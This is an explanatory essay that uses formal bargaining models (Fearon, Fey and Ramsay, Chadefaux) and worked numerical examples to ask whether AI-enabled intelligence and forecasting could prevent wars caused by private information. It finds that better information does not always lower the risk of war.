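# Whether AI-enabled intelligence and forecasting could remove information-based causes of war

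## Why can missing information lead to war?

The bargaining model of war, a theory in political science, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, often a piece of territory. Both would lose lives and money by fighting over it, so both should prefer to divide it peacefully on roughly the terms a war would produce. One leading explanation of why they sometimes fight anyway is that each lacks information the other has. A state that underestimates its rival asks for too much, and the rival fights rather than concede.

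If rivals could see each other's strength clearly, they could agree to the terms a war would produce without fighting it. Georg Simmel (1904), in *The Sociology of Conflict*, held that exact knowledge of the two sides' comparative strength would do more than anything else to prevent a struggle, but that very often only the fight supplies that knowledge. An essay on espionage in Engelsberg Ideas argues that competent intelligence services on both sides can close the information gaps that block a settlement, though it also gives reasons why spying might do the opposite. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a forum post that grew out of a summer research project, considers whether AI could close these gaps and reaches a sceptical conclusion, because states would have reasons to create new uncertainty.

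AI-enabled intelligence covers several jobs. One is reading raw material such as images, intercepted signals and text. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes how Maven, a Pentagon project dating from 2017, finds and identifies objects in imagery and video, and how military analysts already use it daily. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, wants similar help with its own data. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects work that takes days or weeks to go much faster. A second job is estimating strength, which means using a count of ships and launchers to judge who would win. Conflict forecasting uses data to estimate the probability, place or deadliness of future fighting. Monitoring tracks forces continuously, so that analysts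 can see changes soon after they happen. Governments may also use such systems in deciding whether to go to war. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) takes that prospect as the starting point for a collection of articles on AI and the resort to force.

### The bargaining range

The modern form of the argument that missing information can cause war comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). Fearon asked whether war could happen between states that weigh the losses and act sensibly. He therefore set aside, without rejecting, two familiar explanations: that leaders are irrational, and that leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses.

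His puzzle is that war always looks wasteful afterwards, because both sides would have done better to reach the same outcome without fighting. So to explain a war, we have to show what stopped the two sides from finding a deal that both preferred, not just that a state expected to gain from fighting.

Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 1, which they can divide. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, A gets p - a from fighting, so A will accept any share larger than that. B gets 1 - p - b, so B will accept any deal that leaves A with less than p + b. Any division that gives A between p - a and p + b is therefore better than war for both of them. This is the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the total cost of the war.

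In Fearon's example, two players can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. An unequal balance of power shifts this range of splits but does not eliminate it. If the first player had a four in five chance of winning, the range for that player's share would run from $60 to $100.

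The model measures the costs a and b relative to the value of the prize, so they depend on more than casualties and money. A state that cares a great deal about the territory has a low cost in these units, even if it expects to lose many soldiers. The costs a and b therefore reflect each state's resolve, meaning the costs it will bear for the thing in dispute. A resolute B has a small b and will fight over a demand that a less resolute B would accept.

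The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it, that the states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains much, although the last assumption looks like the weakest because two princes cannot share one throne. States can add cash or concessions on other issues, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. He grants that nationalism has made land harder to trade, but attributes this more to domestic politics than to the nature of land.

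### Private information

The two sides may fail to find a range that exists. Suppose both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning. Each then values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars usually begin this way, when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon argued that two governments reasoning perfectly from the same evidence would reach the same estimate, so a disagreement between such governments must come from evidence that only one of them holds.

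Private information is what one state knows about its own strength, costs or aims and its rival does not, such as the quality of its army's training, a war plan, or what an ally has promised. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives a current example. A state can use satellite images to see a rival's equipment and estimate the capacity of its data centres, but it is much harder to learn from afar which algorithms run inside them or what the resulting AI can do.

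Fearon also attributed some disagreement to the limits of human reasoning. War is complicated, and analysts who share every fact can still differ about how a new weapon or tactic will perform. He suspected that such differences matter more than secrets do in disagreements about military strength. If secrets about strength were often decisive, leaders who met unexpected firmness in a crisis should have concluded that their rival was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, though leaders often revised their view of a rival's resolve. This is mildly encouraging for the use of AI, since a better method of estimation could reduce honest disagreement without anyone giving up a secret.

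However, better information is not always shared. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026), a recent formal analysis that cites Fearon's account, studies what happens when each party learns more accurately what it stands to gain and that knowledge stays private. An AI system that helps a government understand its own position provides this kind of knowledge, because it does not by itself inform the rival.

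### A worked example

Suppose A and B are bargaining over a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each side 0.1. B knows whether it is weak or strong, but A doesn't and thinks the two are equally likely. A would win a war with probability 0.6 if B is weak and 0.3 if B is strong. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

A weak B would get 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting, so it accepts any demand up to 0.7. A strong B would get 0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6, so it accepts any demand up to 0.4. The bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7 if B is weak and from 0.2 to 0.4 if B is strong. A peaceful deal exists in either case, but the ranges do not overlap, and A has to choose its demand without knowing whether B is weak or strong.

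| | If B is weak | If B is strong | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands 0.7 | B accepts, A gets 0.7 | War, A gets 0.2 | 0.45 |
| A demands 0.4 | B accepts, A gets 0.4 | B accepts, A gets 0.4 | 0.40 |
| A knows B's type | A demands and gets 0.7 | A demands and gets 0.4 | 0.55 |

The 0.2 in the first row is A's value for fighting a strong B, 0.3 - 0.1. Demanding 0.7 gives A 0.45 on average, compared with a safe 0.4, so A takes the risk, and war follows half the time. A makes no mistake, because it knows that a strong B will fight and the larger demand is still better on average. It would make the same demand whenever it put the chance of a weak B above 40 percent.

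If war cost A more than 0.2, the safe demand would be better than the gamble. Fearon proves a more general result for a B whose costs could lie anywhere on a continuous scale. He shows that when A's own cost of fighting is small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war. In his version the two sides agree about who would win and A is unsure only about B's costs, so uncertainty about resolve alone can lead to war.

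With full information there is no war, because A asks a weak B for 0.7 and a strong B for 0.4, and either one accepts. The saving averages 0.1, half of the 0.2 that a war would have destroyed. A gets all of it because A makes the only offer. B still ends up with 0.3 if weak and 0.6 if strong, as before. Other bargaining rules would divide the saving differently, but the example shows that a state can gain little when its rival sees its strength more clearly.

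### Why B cannot simply tell A the truth

B cannot reduce the risk of war by announcing its type before A makes a demand, because a weak B would also claim to be strong. If A believed the claim, it would demand 0.4 of the prize instead of 0.7. A weak B would then keep 0.6 instead of 0.3, and it would lose nothing by making the claim. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement. It still thinks the two types are equally likely and demands 0.7, and the risk of war remains one half.

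A state can gain by appearing stronger, weaker or more resolved than it is. This is called an incentive to misrepresent, and it is central to Fearon's argument. Ignorance alone would explain war poorly, since two states that both want to avoid the losses of war could tell each other what they know. Fearon proves that in his model, announcements that a state can make at no loss to itself change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not choose at random among demands.

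His main historical case is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures by Austria-Hungary against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect because Berlin expected Russia to talk this way whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, Gottlieb von Jagow, the German secretary of state, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

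The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, by contrast, hid how firmly Germany stood behind Austria, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor to the British public or to the Social Democrats at home. For the same reason, he avoided asking London directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time backing down had become harder for both Austria and Germany. Historians still dispute how much Germany wanted the war, and the more it wanted war, the less well the case fits the theory.

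### Costly signals

If B can't convince its rival with words, it can take an action whose drawbacks would deter a bluffer. Political scientists call this a costly signal. Fearon lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making public commitments that would hurt a leader at home if the leader didn't keep them.

In the example as it stands, a strong B would give up nothing to prove its strength, because A would take the whole gain from peace. Suppose instead that A, once convinced of B's type, settles in the middle of the bargaining range. A strong B then keeps 0.7 and a weak B keeps 0.4. Bluffing would gain the weak B 0.3, so a signal deters bluffing only if sending it would take more than that from the weak B. But the strong B can get 0.6 by fighting, so it will give up at most 0.1 to settle for 0.7. A signal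 that takes the same amount from both types therefore cannot work.

B can signal its strength through an act that risks war, because a weak B has more to fear from war than a strong one. Suppose mobilisation starts a war with probability r. A weak B that mobilises expects 0.7 - 0.4r, and stops bluffing only when r is above 0.75. A strong B expects 0.7 - 0.1r, which is still better than the 0.6 it would get by fighting for certain. The signal therefore separates the two types, but it leaves the strong B with a three-in-four chance of war. Across both types, the risk of war falls from 50 percent to about 38 percent. Other numbers would give a better result, but this mechanism is behind Fearon's warning that costly signals do not in general remove the danger of war and can even increase it.

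AI in weapons may make signals of resolve harder to read. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points out that when a state sends machines instead of soldiers, its opponent cannot tell whether it is using its most effective tool or is unwilling to take losses. The opponent then has reason to doubt the state's resolve and to test it some other way. Lindsay concludes that AI's effect on war is indeterminate, because AI can change the balance of power, the costs of fighting, the demands states make and the uncertainty around all three, and these changes do not all affect the risk of war in the same direction.

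States can also disagree about their relative military strength, as Fearon illustrates with the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Together, the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. The Russians were confident that Japan would not dare to attack, so they refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's estimate rested on better evidence, because its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian forces in the region and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own largely untested army.

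Most historians of the case think Japan would have accepted a compromise, so it had every reason to correct the Russian view. But it could not, because Russia would not have believed an unsupported claim about the quality of Japanese troops, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia to stop it. If a machine had given Russia an accurate estimate independently, Russia would not have needed to take Japan's word, but anything that exposed Japan's plan would still have lowered Japan's chance of winning.

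### Commitment problems

War can start even when both sides know all the facts. In a commitment problem, a deal fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. Suppose everyone can see that A would win with probability 0.3 this year and 0.6 from next year on. A would like to promise that it will not use its new strength to demand more, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong, and B may prefer to fight now, while it still has a 0.7 chance of winning. Fearon finds this logic in German fears of Russia's growing army before 1914. An advantage to striking first can have the same effect. If each side's losses from fighting equal 0.1 of the value in dispute, and attacking first rather than second raises a state's chance of victory by more than 0.2, every possible settlement leaves at least one side better off attacking. Better intelligence about the rival's forces does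 not help in either case, and a more accurate forecast of A's rise could even make B surer that it should act now. The two states lack someone to enforce the deal. *Freeing Thucydides*, a forum post that its author labels speculative, describes AI systems in that role, which would control weapons and follow rules they could not abandon. That is a much larger step than using AI for intelligence and forecasting.

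## What would both sides have to know for war to become avoidable?

A commitment problem can lead to war even between two states that know everything about each other, so no amount of information would make every war avoidable. When missing information is the obstacle, a state may be unsure of its rival's strength, its rival's resolve, or how much its rival knows about it. AI is better placed to fill some of these gaps than others. Analysts can count launchers in satellite images, but resolve depends on what leaders would be willing to lose. And the images don't show whether the rival knows its launchers have been seen.

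### Results that hold for any negotiation

In the earlier example, A made one demand and B either accepted it or fought. Real crises have no such fixed rules. Either side can make proposals, a third party can carry messages, and a state can attack in the middle of talks. Small changes to the rules can change a model's predictions. In one well-known model of alternating offers, peaceful outcomes appear once a state is allowed to attack in the same round it makes a proposal. A finding that missing information leads to war could therefore result only from the rules the modeller chose.

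Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, asked whether any bargaining procedure, whatever its rules, could keep two states from ever fighting. Nobody could check every possible procedure individually, so they used the revelation principle, a shortcut from economics.

Suppose two states are about to negotiate under some procedure, however complicated, and each has worked out its best strategy for every type it might be, such as weak or strong. They give these strategies to a clerk. Each state then privately tells the clerk its type, and the clerk plays out the negotiation for them and announces the result. If a weak state could do better by telling the clerk it was strong, it could also have done better in the original negotiation by acting as a strong state would. But it was already using its best strategy, so lying cannot help it. States could therefore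 reach any result of a negotiation by reporting honestly to a clerk instead. So if no clerk can guarantee peace while keeping honesty worthwhile, no conference, arbitration or exchange of offers can guarantee it either.

Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a simple model of a crisis in which each country privately knows whether its costs of war are high or low. Country 1 issues a challenge. Country 2 gives in if its costs are high and resists if they are low. If country 2 resists, country 1 backs down if its own costs are high and fights if they are low. A clerk who applied these strategies to the countries' reports would announce war only when both reported low costs. A high-cost country 1 has no reason to report low costs, because against a low-cost rival the lie would lead to war, which it likes less than backing down.

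They also require agreements to be voluntary. Economists who study bargaining usually assume that people cannot back out of a contract they have agreed to. No one enforces agreements between states, so a state can back out, and it will reject any settlement worth less to it than war. It will judge the value of war using whatever it has learned during the talks, including what it can infer about the rival from the rival's offer.

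### When only resolve is private

Fey and Ramsay illustrate private resolve with Britain's view of Germany in the 1930s. The Foreign Office had a fairly good picture of German armaments and the European balance of power, but it did not know how far Hitler would go to get the territory he wanted.

Suppose both states know that A would win a war with probability 0.6, but neither knows the other's costs. An arbitrator proposes that A take 0.6 of the prize and B take 0.4. If they fought, A would get 0.6 minus its costs, and B would get 0.4 minus its costs. Neither can do better by fighting, however small its costs are, so both accept. The arbitrator doesn't need to know how resolved either state is, and neither gains by exaggerating its resolve, because nothing it says will change the split. So when only costs are private, at least one voluntary procedure avoids war.

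But this split gives a state nothing for its resolve, and Fey and Ramsay prove that the same is true of every procedure that always keeps the peace. If resolute states got better terms, irresolute states would imitate them, since doing so could not lead to war. Every type of state must therefore expect the same settlement. If costs can be as low as zero, that settlement must on average match the odds of winning. A state can profit from its resolve only under a procedure that sometimes leads to war. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) extends the argument to leaders whose publics may punish them for how they handle a crisis. Under an always-peaceful procedure, every type of leader still gets the same payoff, whatever form the punishment takes.

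This is consistent with Fearon's finding that uncertainty about costs can lead to war by itself. In Fearon's model, A names its own demand, and a state in that position may not want an arbitrator. If A's chance of winning is still 0.6, war costs A 0.05, and B's cost is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3, then a low-cost B will let A have up to 0.65 and a high-cost B up to 0.9. If A demands 0.9, it gets 0.9 half the time and a war worth 0.55 the other half, for an average of 0.725. That is more than A would get from the safe demand of 0.65 or from the arbitrator's 0.6, so A has good reason to turn the arbitrator away, even though this means war half the time. Fey and Ramsay show that a peaceful procedure exists but leave open whether states would agree to use it.

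### When strength is private

After the 1967 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight hard if attacked. But before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with than uncertainty about costs, because one state's strength affects what war is worth to the other. If B's army turns out to be better than A thought, A's prospects in a war get worse, but they stay the same if only B's costs turn out to be lower.

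In the earlier example, A would win with probability 0.6 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one, and thinks the two equally likely. When war cost each side 0.1, A chose the risky demand, which led to war half the time. An arbitrator could have prevented that war by proposing a fixed share for A between 0.35 and 0.4, which A and both types of B would accept. A's average chance of winning is 0.45, so fighting is worth 0.35 to A. A strong B would get 0.6 by fighting, so it will leave A up to 0.4.

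Now suppose that war costs each side only 0.05.

| Cost of war to each side | Least that A will accept | Most that a strong B will leave for A | Fixed shares for A that everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | None |

In the example with the less destructive war, no fixed split guarantees peace. A more flexible procedure might give 0.65 to a strong B and less to a weak one, but then a weak B would pretend to be strong, because it would get more and, under a procedure that never ends in war, would risk nothing. To guarantee peace, A would therefore have to give every B 0.65, and A would rather fight than concede that much. So no procedure can guarantee peace in this case, even though a bargaining range exists whether B is weak or strong.

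Fey and Ramsay's general result covers cases in which both states have private information about their strength. It depends on the chance of victory that each state's strongest possible type would expect, given what that type knows. The critical value is the amount by which the sum of these two chances exceeds 1. If the combined costs of war, measured as shares of the prize, are below this value, every voluntary procedure carries some risk of war. If the costs equal or exceed it, at least one procedure is always peaceful. In the example, a strong B expects to win with probability 0.7 and A with probability 0.45, so the critical value is 0.15. Combined costs of 0.2 are therefore enough for peace, but costs of 0.1 are not.

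An outside power could make up the shortfall by paying the two sides to settle. In the example, it would have to add 5 percent of the prize's value. The payment must be larger when war would do the two sides less harm and uncertainty is greater, and Fey and Ramsay note that it can approach the value of the whole prize.

The result rules out a guarantee of peace, but some procedures may still lead to fewer wars than others. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) starts from a theoretical finding that a mediator can improve the chances of peace even with no money, no enforcement power and less information than either side.

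### How accurate an estimate of strength has to be

War could become avoidable even if states knew each other's strength only imperfectly. Fey and Ramsay apply their result to a model by the political scientist William Reed, in which state B knows the true odds of victory and state A knows only the range they lie in. When every value in the range is equally likely, an always-peaceful procedure exists only if the two sides' combined costs of war, as a share of the prize, are at least half the width of the range. Suppose A's chance of winning could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Combined costs would then have to be at least 0.2 of the prize. If better estimates narrowed the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, costs of 0.05 would be enough.

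The usual rules, under which A makes a single demand, require more. In Reed's model, the combined costs must be at least as large as the full width of the range for A to make a demand that every type of B accepts. The costs would therefore have to be at least 0.4 before the improvement and 0.1 after it. So a system that estimates military strength could make some wars avoidable even if it left a good deal of error, as long as that error was small compared with the cost of fighting.

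Many formal models of crises assume that states are uncertain about each other's resolve. Fey and Ramsay's results suggest that knowledge of strength may matter more for peace than this emphasis implies. Two states that agree on the odds of winning have a peaceful procedure available even if neither can judge the other's resolve, but they may have none if they disagree about the odds, even when each knows the other's resolve. This is encouraging for AI because military forces leave more physical traces than intentions do.

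Information about strength may be more valuable than information about resolve but less often missing, since Fearon found little sign that secrets about strength were decisive in past crises. Also, knowing the odds prevents war over resolve only if the states accept a settlement based on those odds, and the arbitration example shows why a state might hold out for more.

### What the result leaves out

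Fey and Ramsay assume that the states can divide the prize and that a peaceful settlement wastes none of it. In each version of their model, either costs or strength is private, and they leave the case where both are private to later work. Their main model treats war as a single costly gamble that ends the dispute, but they report that the main results still hold when states can fight for a while and then return to talks.

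The assumption that either state can start a war alone also matters a great deal. Some theorists assume instead that war happens only if both sides choose it. In an earlier model of that kind, Fey and Ramsay found that private information about the odds never led to war. The first assumption seems to fit an attack like Japan's on Pearl Harbor better, an example they cite.

Another simplification is that every dispute ends in war or a settlement. States can also impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks or carry out limited air strikes. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) adds such measures to the theory and finds that some of its general patterns no longer hold. In models with only war or peace, a state that privately expects to do better in a war is at least as likely to fight as one that expects to do worse. But the abilities that help a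 state in a war may help it even more in a limited operation, so it may choose that instead.

In one model that includes limited action as well as war and peace, a weak defender gets 0.1 from war and 0.05 from limited action, while a strong defender gets 0.2 and 0.3. The weak defender therefore goes to war and the strong one does not. A real example is Israel's response to the nuclear reactor it discovered in Syria in 2006. Israeli leaders saw a nuclear-armed Syria as an existential threat, and they had a secret electronic means of disabling Syrian air defences. Models with only war and peace would suggest that such a state was close to war. Instead, Israel used the electronic attack to support a limited air strike that destroyed a critical part of the nuclear programme. So even if an AI system correctly judged a rival to be strong, that would not show that the rival was more likely to start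 a war. Analysts would also need to know what else the rival could do with the same abilities.

The odds of victory are also fixed in Fey and Ramsay's account, so no state fears that its rival will grow stronger and demand more later. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) used laboratory experiments to separate the effect of private information from that of the commitment problem, which is hard to do with historical records because real crises seldom differ in only one respect. The commitment problem sharply increased the frequency of conflict. When power was shifting, however, private information made no significant difference to how often conflict occurred. Quek then studied Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War to check whether the effect of the commitment problem was realistic.

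The experiment's result is a reason not to expect much from better intelligence when one state is rising quickly. It is weaker evidence about rivals whose relative power is stable, because the experiment made its comparison while power was shifting. A difference that is not statistically significant could also be real but too small for the experiment to detect.

### Knowing what the rival knows

In Reed's model, when better estimates narrowed the range of A's odds, both states knew the new range, and each knew that the other knew it. Real estimates of strength are often secret, which creates another information problem that can lead to war even when the estimates are right.

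Philosophers distinguish between facts that everyone knows and facts that are common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. When one student says so aloud, all of them know that the others know, and know that the others know that they know, and so on without end.

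Chadefaux's *What the Enemy Knows* applies this distinction to war. In its model, A knows whether it is weak or strong. B may also know, but A does not know whether B does. A numerical example shows how a war can start.

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.4 if it is weak and 0.8 if it is strong, and that war costs each side 0.1. B initially thinks there is a one in four chance that A is weak, and there is a one in five chance that B's intelligence service has discovered the truth. If B doesn't know the truth, it thinks A would win with probability 0.7, so it values fighting at 0.2 and will let A have up to 0.8. If B knows A is weak, it values fighting at 0.5 and will let A have no more than 0.5.

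A weak A could demand 0.5 and be sure of getting it, or demand 0.8, as a strong A would. Four times out of five, B is uninformed and gives in. Otherwise, B knows that A is weak and fights, and A gets 0.3. Bluffing yields 0.7 on average, which is more than 0.5, so A bluffs. If B has learned the truth, the two states go to war because A does not know that B knows, even though both know exactly how strong A is and what the war will cost.

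The war depends on A thinking that B is probably ignorant. If A were certain, correctly, that B knew nothing, A would bluff and B would give in, avoiding war but leaving B with a bad bargain. If A thought it more than two thirds likely that B knew the truth, a weak A would do better not to bluff. Even an uninformed B would never concede more than 0.9, and at those odds demanding 0.9 would be worth less to a weak A than the safe 0.5.

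B cannot solve the problem by announcing that it knows how strong A is. An uninformed B would make the same announcement, because a weak A that believed it would lower its demand from 0.8 to 0.5. The announcement therefore carries no information, and Chadefaux shows that allowing B to send such messages does not change the probability of war. This is another case of the incentive to misrepresent, but it concerns B's knowledge of A rather than B's own strength.

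More rounds of bargaining may not prevent war, even though A could start with a high demand and lower it if B refused. Chadefaux considers a B that might be gullible (fairly sure that A is strong), undecided, or sceptical (fairly sure that A is weak). A gullible B accepts a high first demand. If B refuses, A can be certain of avoiding war by lowering its demand far enough. But if B is still quite likely to be undecided, A has reason to bluff again, and a sceptical B will fight after two excessive demands. His proof for two rounds applies when B is more likely than not to be someone A can hope to fool.

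An unlimited number of rounds does not remove the risk either, because a B that knows A is weak will not wait forever. Chadefaux gives an example in which a weak A wins with probability 0.4, war costs each side 0.1, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by a tenth. B can get 0.5 by fighting now. The best deal A could credibly offer later would give B 0.7. That deal is worth about 0.51 to B today if it comes after three rounds of delay, but about 0.46 if it comes after four, which is less than B gets by fighting now. A therefore has only a few rounds to find out what B knows. In this example, four possible levels of knowledge on B's side may be enough to make a risk of war unavoidable.

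### What this means for secret intelligence

Intelligence services usually try to hide what they have learned, since a rival that discovers the leak can close it. An AI system that helps B's analysts find weaknesses in A's forces makes B more likely to know the truth. If A is unaware of the improvement, it will keep making demands that only an ignorant B would accept, as in the example, where B's secret discovery leads to war instead of a bad bargain.

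B could prove that it knows by describing A's weakness in detail, which an uninformed B could not do. But A might then repair the weakness, and might also work out how B found it. In the example, B has little reason to take this risk, because it gets 0.5 whether it fights or A learns that B knows and lowers its demand. As in the first worked example, the whole saving from avoiding war goes to A. Under a rule that split the saving between them, B would have more reason to reveal what it knew.

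A reputation for good intelligence might discourage some bluffing without revealing any particular secret. If A is weak, it stops bluffing when it thinks B is likely to know the truth, whether or not B does. If every government believed that its rivals' systems could detect a weak army, fewer would try to pass one off as strong. Published estimates based on images that anyone can buy could be more effective, since both governments could read them and each would know that the other had. Such estimates would help with ships and launchers, but not with a weakness that B had discovered by intercepting messages and did not want to disclose.

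AI may also make such a reputation harder to judge. Delaney's point that algorithms are hard to assess from afar applies to the systems that intelligence services use. A could know that B had bought a lot of computing power and still underestimate what B's analysts could learn with it. A would then bluff against a rival that could see through the bluff.

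## Does better intelligence lower the risk of war?

Fey and Ramsay found that war can become avoidable even when estimates of strength are imperfect, provided the remaining error is small compared with the cost of fighting. AI may not reduce error that much, at least at first. It will probably improve intelligence gradually, and more for some states than for others. Partial improvements can raise or lower the risk of war, depending on what a state believed beforehand and which other states also learn more.

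### A spy report that is sometimes wrong

In the basic example, war costs each side 0.1. A can demand 0.7, which B accepts only if it is weak, or 0.4, which B accepts either way. A risks war by demanding 0.7 whenever it thinks B is more than 40 percent likely to be weak.

Now suppose A gets a spy report before it makes its demand. The report describes B as weak or strong, and it is right with probability r = 0.8, whichever type B is.

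If A initially thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, then without the report A demands 0.7 and the risk of war is 0.5. A report that B is weak raises A's estimate of the probability that B is weak to 0.8, and A still demands 0.7. A report that B is strong lowers that estimate to 0.2, and A demands 0.4. War now happens only if B is strong but is wrongly reported as weak, so the risk falls by four fifths, to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

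But suppose A initially puts the probability that B is weak at only 0.3. Without a report, A makes the safe demand of 0.4 and there is no war. With the report, A is told that B is weak 38 percent of the time, made up of 24 percent from correct reports (0.3 × 0.8) and 14 percent from false ones (0.7 × 0.2). A report of weakness is therefore right about 63 percent of the time, which is enough for A to demand 0.7. That demand leads to war whenever the report is wrong, so the report raises a cautious A's risk of war from zero to 0.14, even though it lowered the risk for a bold A.

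| Accuracy of the report (r) | Risk of war if A first puts the chance of a weak B at 0.5 | Risk of war if A first puts it at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.175 | 0.245 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

A report that is right 55 percent of the time does not change the risk of war, because A would make the same demand regardless of the report's findings. The cautious A begins to act on the report when its accuracy reaches about 61 percent, and the risk then jumps from zero to about 27 percent, its highest level. Each further improvement in accuracy lowers the risk, but only a nearly perfect report brings it back close to zero.

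The cautious A still wants the report, because at r = 0.8 its average payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.444. B loses 0.072 on average, because a weak B now often faces the larger demand. Of that loss, 0.044 goes to A and war destroys the other 0.028. So we can't assume that governments will turn down intelligence just because it makes war more likely.

Mistaking a strong B for a weak one causes a war, while mistaking a weak B for a strong one only leaves A with a worse bargain. Suppose A initially puts the chance that B is strong at 0.5 and has a system that wrongly classifies a strong B as weak 5 percent of the time and a weak B as strong 35 percent of the time. This system is also right 80 percent of the time overall, but the risk of war is 0.025 instead of 0.1, and A's average payoff is lower by less than 0.01. A government could therefore greatly reduce the risk of war, while giving up little,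 by tuning its system to avoid underestimating rivals. A single accuracy score would not show whether it had done so.

All of this assumes that A knows how accurate the report is. If a cautious A believes r is 0.8 when r is really 0.6, A acts on a report it should have ignored, and the risk of war rises from zero to 0.28.

### How news can reduce uncertainty and still lead to war

In *Learning to Fight*, Fey (2015) found an effect related to the jump in the table, using a model where B's strength can lie anywhere on a scale instead of being one of two types. B knows A's true chance of winning, while A initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A then gets one piece of news, for example from a skirmish, a war elsewhere or a spy. The probability that the news is good equals A's true chance of winning. Whether the news is good or bad, A becomes less uncertain, in that the variance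 of its estimate falls from 1/12 to 1/18.

If war again costs each side 0.1, then without any news A demands 0.9 and the risk of war is 80 percent. After bad news, A lowers its demand to 0.7, but the risk rises to 84 percent because B is now more likely to be strong enough to refuse even the smaller demand. Fey shows that bad news increases the risk whenever the two sides' combined costs are below a quarter of the prize. Good news can also increase it when the combined costs are above three quarters of the prize, because A then raises its demand too far.

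The result is about what happens after a particular piece of news. With costs of 0.1 each, good news lowers the risk to about 67 percent, so the average over good and bad news is about 76 percent, slightly lower than with no news. The case of the cautious A with the spy report is worse, because the average risk itself goes up. Fey also shows that for some values of the costs, A is almost certain to receive a series of signals, even a long one, that makes war more likely than no signals would. The risk has to disappear only in the very long run.

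This differs from William Reed's finding that a narrower range of estimates lowers the risk of war. Reed narrowed the range while keeping its average the same. Real intelligence usually changes the average as well, and the state then changes its demands. An AI system that halved the error in estimates of a rival army's strength would almost certainly also lead some governments to conclude that the army was weaker than they had thought.

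### Arms or intelligence

A government that spends money on intelligence has less to spend on weapons. Philip Arena and Scott Wolford modeled this choice in 2012. As Fey describes the model, a state that is unsure of its opponent's strength decides how much to spend on arms and how much on intelligence. It then receives a signal about the opponent, and the signal is more accurate if the state spent more on intelligence. Arena and Wolford show that the state can rationally choose a level of spending at which it may receive a signal that makes war more likely than if it had gathered no intelligence.

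The basic example shows why such a state need not be making a mistake. A report with r = 0.8 raises the average payoff of the A that starts at 0.5 from 0.45 to 0.50. Weapons that raised A's chance of winning by 0.05 against either type of B would add the same amount, provided B did not arm in response. The report would cut the risk of war from 0.5 to 0.1, while the weapons would leave it at 0.5. For the A that starts at 0.3, the report would add 0.044 to the average payoff and raise the risk of war from zero to 0.14, while weapons of equal value would leave the risk at zero. In both cases, a finance ministry that considered only the return to its own state would value the two purchases equally.

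If AI makes intelligence cheaper relative to weapons, governments will probably buy more of it. The effect on war depends on how those governments would have behaved without it. More intelligence would restrain states that were already inclined to take risks, but it would make some cautious states bolder. Some states also will not use the intelligence AI makes available. Lindsey (2016) argues that states will often fail to gather information about their opponents or disclose information about themselves, so uncertainty can still lead to war even when states are able to gather information.

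### Finding out one's own strength

So far B has always known how strong it is. In practice a government may not know how well its own army would fight, or how its public would react to a war, and it can spend money to find out. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) gives the example of Russia's 1999 Zapad exercises, held partly to judge how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be.

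In the model, B can pay to learn its own strength in secret. A then makes an offer without knowing whether B has learned anything. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be any value from 0.3 to 0.7, and war costs each side 0.15. On average, B would get 0.5 - 0.15 = 0.35 from fighting. If B knows no more than that, A can offer it 0.35, and B accepts.

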